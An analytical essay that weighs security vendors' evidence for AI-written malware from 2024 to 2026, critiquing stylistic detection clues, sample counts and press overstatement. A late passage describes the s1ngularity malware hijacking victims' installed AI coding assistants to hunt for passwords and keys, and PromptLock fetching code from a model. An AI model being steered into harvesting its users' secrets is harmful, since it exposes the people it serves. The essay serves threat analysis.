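| January 2025 | July–September 2024 | HTML files with "hallmarks" of generative AI |
| September 2025 | April–June 2025 | Nothing in the key findings |
| December 2025 | July–September 2025 | Nothing in the key findings |
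| March 2026 | October–December 2025 | "Vibe-hacking" scripts |
| June 2026 | January–March 2026 | An infostealer that was "likely vibe-coded" |
| September 2026 | April–June 2026 | Fake AI trading tools as bait |

HP Wolf Security focused the September 2025 edition on realistic fake invoices and the misuse of Windows' own tools. Philstar Tech (2025) still introduced it by warning that AI had armed cybercriminals. HP picks campaigns partly for their novelty, so the absence of AI from two editions doesn't show that attackers used it less in 2025.

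AI reappeared in September 2026 as a lure. *HP warns of AI lures & QR phishing targeting crypto* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that attackers advertised AI trading agents to cryptocurrency owners and delivered malware that replaced their wallet extensions with fraudulent copies. Lagonsin mentions no claim that AI wrote the malware.

### HP's evidence after 2024

HP caught the January 2025 case in the quarter after the AsyncRAT campaign. The attacker again used HTML smuggling, this time to deliver XWorm, another remote access trojan, and HP noted the resemblance. If the same person or kit was behind both campaigns, they count as one case rather than two. HP did not name the hallmarks of AI use in its summary. It concluded that attackers' use of AI to deliver malware was growing, but two similar campaigns can't establish that.

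In the March 2026 case, a fake PDF invoice sent victims to a compromised website, which started a download and then redirected them to Booking.com to avoid suspicion. The downloaded scripts installed XWorm and Formbook, an infostealer. HP's clues to AI use, as Reutsky summarised them, were clean structure, verbose comments and template-like code without obfuscation. Reutsky added that the attacker had either bought the commented script, with instructions for its operator, or generated it with AI. Both could be true, since a seller could also have used AI. But HP found the same loader in several campaigns, which suggests a commercial toolkit. This makes it more plausible than in 2024 that the comments were written for paying customers.

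HP left this alternative out of its press release. In the version carried by Digital IT News as *HP Threat Insights Report Shows AI Attacks Evade Defenses*, HP stated flatly that attackers "are using AI to generate ready-made infection scripts". HP called the attacks "Low-Effort AI-Built" in its headline, but in the first sentence it claimed only "strong indications" that attackers were using AI.

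The same edition described "flat-pack" malware, which attackers assemble from cheap components probably bought on criminal forums. Unrelated attackers use different bait and payloads, but the scripts and installers in between are identical. In January 2025, HP had described a very similar pattern in two campaigns, which hid code in images on archive.org and used the same loader to deliver different payloads. HP made no claim about AI in either campaign. Ready-made parts save attackers time with or without AI, so HP's observation that campaigns have become quicker to build is weak evidence of AI use by itself.

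Holland's comment on the March edition was more modest than HP's 2024 claim that AI allows "more damaging attacks". He said attackers "are not using AI to raise the bar" but to work faster and with less effort.

Press coverage again claimed more than HP had. Mitchell (2026), in *HP warns of AI-fuelled 'flat-pack' cyberattacks surge*, reported an increase in such campaigns, and The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Cybercriminals deploy AI-built malware in new attack wave* announced a wave, but HP had published no count of AI-assisted attacks to support either claim. ITPro's *DIY hackers are turning to 'flat-pack' malware components to speed up attacks* said that attackers had used AI to create the fake invoice, whereas HP had attributed the scripts to AI.

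In the June 2026 case, the code suspected of being AI-written was the payload itself. In early January, a user downloaded a Python script supposedly for finding lost cryptocurrency wallets. It collected passwords, photos and wallet files and sent them to a Discord channel, so the attacker didn't need to run a server. HP Wolf Security based its judgement on the code's structure, naming patterns and heavy use of emojis, which it considered consistent with code "produced or heavily modified through AI assistance".

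Emojis may be a better clue than comments, since programmers rarely had reason to put them in scripts before chatbots began doing so routinely. But someone imitating a friendly consumer app might also add them to on-screen messages. HP described no test like the one its researchers ran in 2024, and it still gave no figure for how often human-written malware has the same features. HP has more cases than in 2024, but the evidence in each is still stylistic. HP Wolf Security's summary kept the word "likely", while the social-media title of Udinmwen's article called the scripts "AI-coded" without it.

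The June edition also gives a good reason not to rely on comments alone. HP found a heavily obfuscated script, used to deliver the GuLoader downloader, that the attacker had padded with comments. HP thought the padding was meant to interfere with automated scanning and slow down analysts. These comments don't explain the code, so an analyst reading the script would probably not confuse them with a chatbot's, but a program that only counts comments could easily flag the script as AI-written.

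Another script in the edition logged its installation steps in detail. HP suggested only that the attacker had added the logging for testing and forgotten to remove it, though a chatbot might well write code like that.

### Arctic Wolf's count of files

Arctic Wolf searched for stylistic clues on a much larger scale, running YARA rules, which match patterns in files, across several malware repositories. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 distinct files matched at least one of its rules for signs of AI.

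Many of these rules rely on the same clues HP uses. A rule for emojis in batch files (simple Windows scripts) produced 30% of the matches, and a more general emoji rule produced another 9%. A rule for batch files with more comments than code produced 5%, but files padded with comments could also trigger it. Arctic Wolf published no error rate for any of the rules, so it is unknown how many of the 22,331 files people wrote without AI.

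Some of Arctic Wolf's evidence is much better. When DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, searches the web, it inserts numbered citation markers into its answers, and Arctic Wolf found such markers in the middle of malicious code. A programmer has practically no reason to type one, so almost no human-written scripts contain them, and even a single marker greatly raises the probability of AI involvement. It doesn't prove that the attacker personally used DeepSeek, because people copy code from one another.

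Arctic Wolf also reviewed 92 scripts by hand and found that more than half had filenames beginning with "deepseek_". It chose these scripts partly because they had distinctive markers of where they came from, so that proportion is less informative than it looks.

When Arctic Wolf collected the files, signature-based antivirus programs, which compare files with known malware, had not flagged 39% of them. Arctic Wolf took this as a sign of evasion or new construction, but some of the files may have been harmless. It found scripts that crashed immediately because they tried to load a well-known hacking program as if it were a Python library. An innocent script with emojis could also have ended up in a repository. The 39% figure would be more informative if Arctic Wolf had also given the percentage for new files with no signs of AI.

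It linked only 1.4% of the files, a little over 300, to known attackers or targeted attacks, and assigned the rest to "unknown or lower-skill actors". That category combines two different groups, since an unidentified author may be highly skilled. Skilled authors are also the most likely to remove the traces that the rules depend on.

Arctic Wolf's monthly counts averaged 1,867 from March to August 2025 and 1,845 from September 2025 to January 2026, so they don't show steady growth. The company recorded 155 submissions in February 2025 and 1,441 in March, and connected the jump with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. But it has no figures from before the release, and if its one-year window opened in the last days of February, 155 files would be about the normal rate for those few days.

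### Unit 42's search for infections

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines how much of this material reaches anyone. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from its customers' computers. It found 12 of them, or 3%.

Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the demonstration ransomware used a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can recover the money.

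Unit 42 defined AI-enabled malware very broadly. Its definition included a cryptocurrency miner whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in its filename, and would also have included the fake trading agents in HP's September 2026 edition. The definition also matters for the twelve samples. According to Unit 42's sample list, eight are builds of FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers believe its developer partly wrote with AI. (The text gives seven, but the total is twelve only if there are eight.) The evidence for the other four is weaker. One was a fake recipe app that appeared at more than 50 organisations, far more than anything else in the study, and Unit 42 gave no evidence that AI had written it. Unit 42 included another file because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

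The study's endpoint records also run only from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before publication and half a year before HP caught its Python infostealer. Unit 42 searched for exact copies using hashes, which are fingerprints that change if a single byte of the file does. The search would have missed any slightly different version an attacker made with an AI model, and AI makes such versions easy to produce, so twelve is a minimum for these families.

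The 3% figure can't support the conclusion about success in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) without a comparable figure for conventional malware. Plenty of conventional samples in public repositories presumably never reach a Palo Alto Networks customer either. If 3% of them did, AI would have made no difference, and if only 1% did, the AI-linked samples would have done better.

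### How the two studies fit together

| | Arctic Wolf | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many files show signs of AI? | Which AI-linked samples reached customers? |
| Material | 22,331 files from malware repositories | 405 samples from repositories and published research |
| Test for inclusion | Match with a rule for AI traces | AI in the code, the delivery or the branding |
| Period | February 2025–February 2026 | Endpoint records, December 2024–June 2025 |
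| Main result | 39% had no antivirus detections | 12 appeared on endpoints |

Thousands of people can be making malware with AI while very little of it infects anyone. Arctic Wolf counted the malware they made, including failed experiments, and a repository may hold files that were never sent to a victim. Unit 42 looked for malware that had reached its targets, and HP's cases also come from malware that was delivered.

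The companies differ more in the advice they draw from their findings. Pratt of HP, which sells isolation, argued in March 2026 that attackers can repackage malware in minutes, so "detection-based defences can't keep up" and businesses should isolate risky files. Unit 42 wrote that "The AI component does not evade detection" and that products from Palo Alto Networks, which sells detection, had blocked every sample sent to a customer. Arctic Wolf, which also sells detection, recommends several layers of it, based on known signatures, behaviour and machine learning.

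Pratt is right about antivirus programs that look for known files, which are bound to struggle with a constant supply of new ones. Arctic Wolf's 39% figure is consistent with this, despite its problems. But many products watch what a program does, and a newly written infostealer still has to read the browser's passwords and send them somewhere. Pratt gave no evidence that AI-written malware defeats behavioral detection more often than other malware does. HP's figure for email threats that had passed a gateway, which covers all malware, had fallen to at least 10% by the second quarter of 2026.

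Pratt's advice to use isolation didn't depend on the AI finding. In December 2025 he recommended it because attackers were using convincing animations, according to the release carried in Digital IT News' *HP Wolf Security Reports Animated Lures Trick Users Into Malware Infections*. By September 2026 James Wright held Pratt's post at HP and recommended isolation because people move between devices and AI tools.

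Unit 42's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the twelve samples were a random selection of AI-enabled malware, twelve successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not random, since eight belonged to one family and someone had already identified all of them.

### Holland's forecast

Holland's 2024 forecast of AI-written payloads had come true a year before Check Point reported the Konni backdoor. Between 1 and 6 January 2025, little more than three months after the forecast, FunkSec's developer compiled the ransomware builds that Unit 42 studied. Ransomware is a payload, and FunkSec's reached real organisations. Unit 42 took the large number of builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, but this is weak evidence because any programmer can change a few settings and recompile. The other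 researchers' assessments are stronger evidence.

HP's infostealer followed a year later and fits the forecast just as well, if "AI-written" includes code that a person has edited. The best candidate for a payload written almost entirely by AI is a cryptocurrency-mining worm in Arctic Wolf's collection. The name DeepSeek appears in its logs, installation paths and update system. Its author called it a rootkit, meaning malware that hides deep in the operating system, but bugs prevent that part from working.

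None of this made the payloads especially dangerous. HP's infostealer needed a victim who would download an unknown script and run it.

### Attackers' use of AI in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the largest technology companies were reporting that attackers used AI for much more than writing scripts. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Markovic, 2026) summarised Microsoft's annual security report for the year to June 2026. Some Chinese state groups used AI to look for software vulnerabilities, and Russian groups used vibe coding and AI-generated tools to work faster and on a larger scale. North Korean groups used AI to create malware and manage their servers, and some tried AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

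Microsoft and Google also described malware that calls an AI model while it runs. Both people and AI can write malware with or without this feature, so it doesn't show who wrote the code. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that Google announced at least five malware families in November 2025 that used AI to alter themselves and hide. About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection contained code for contacting a model, mostly for simple jobs such as choosing names or writing messages.

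Two of Microsoft's examples used AI models in different ways. PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, contained only written instructions and obtained its working code from a model on the attacker's server. The s1ngularity malware of August 2025 looked for AI coding assistants that victims had already installed and used them to search for passwords and keys. It exposed about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

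In autumn 2026, Google focused on attacks that AI conducts with little human direction. Its September threat report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), had the subtitle "From Prompting to Autonomy". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that both criminals and state groups were increasingly automating their attacks. In the subtitle of its November edition, Google wrote that this activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short companion post, described a shift to autonomous attacks and promoted a Google product that uses AI to stop them.

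HP's data are poorly suited to observing this shift because Sure Click records what happens after someone opens a file or a link, and an AI agent can break in through a company's public website without anyone doing so. Attackers got in through flaws in public-facing applications in 24% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.
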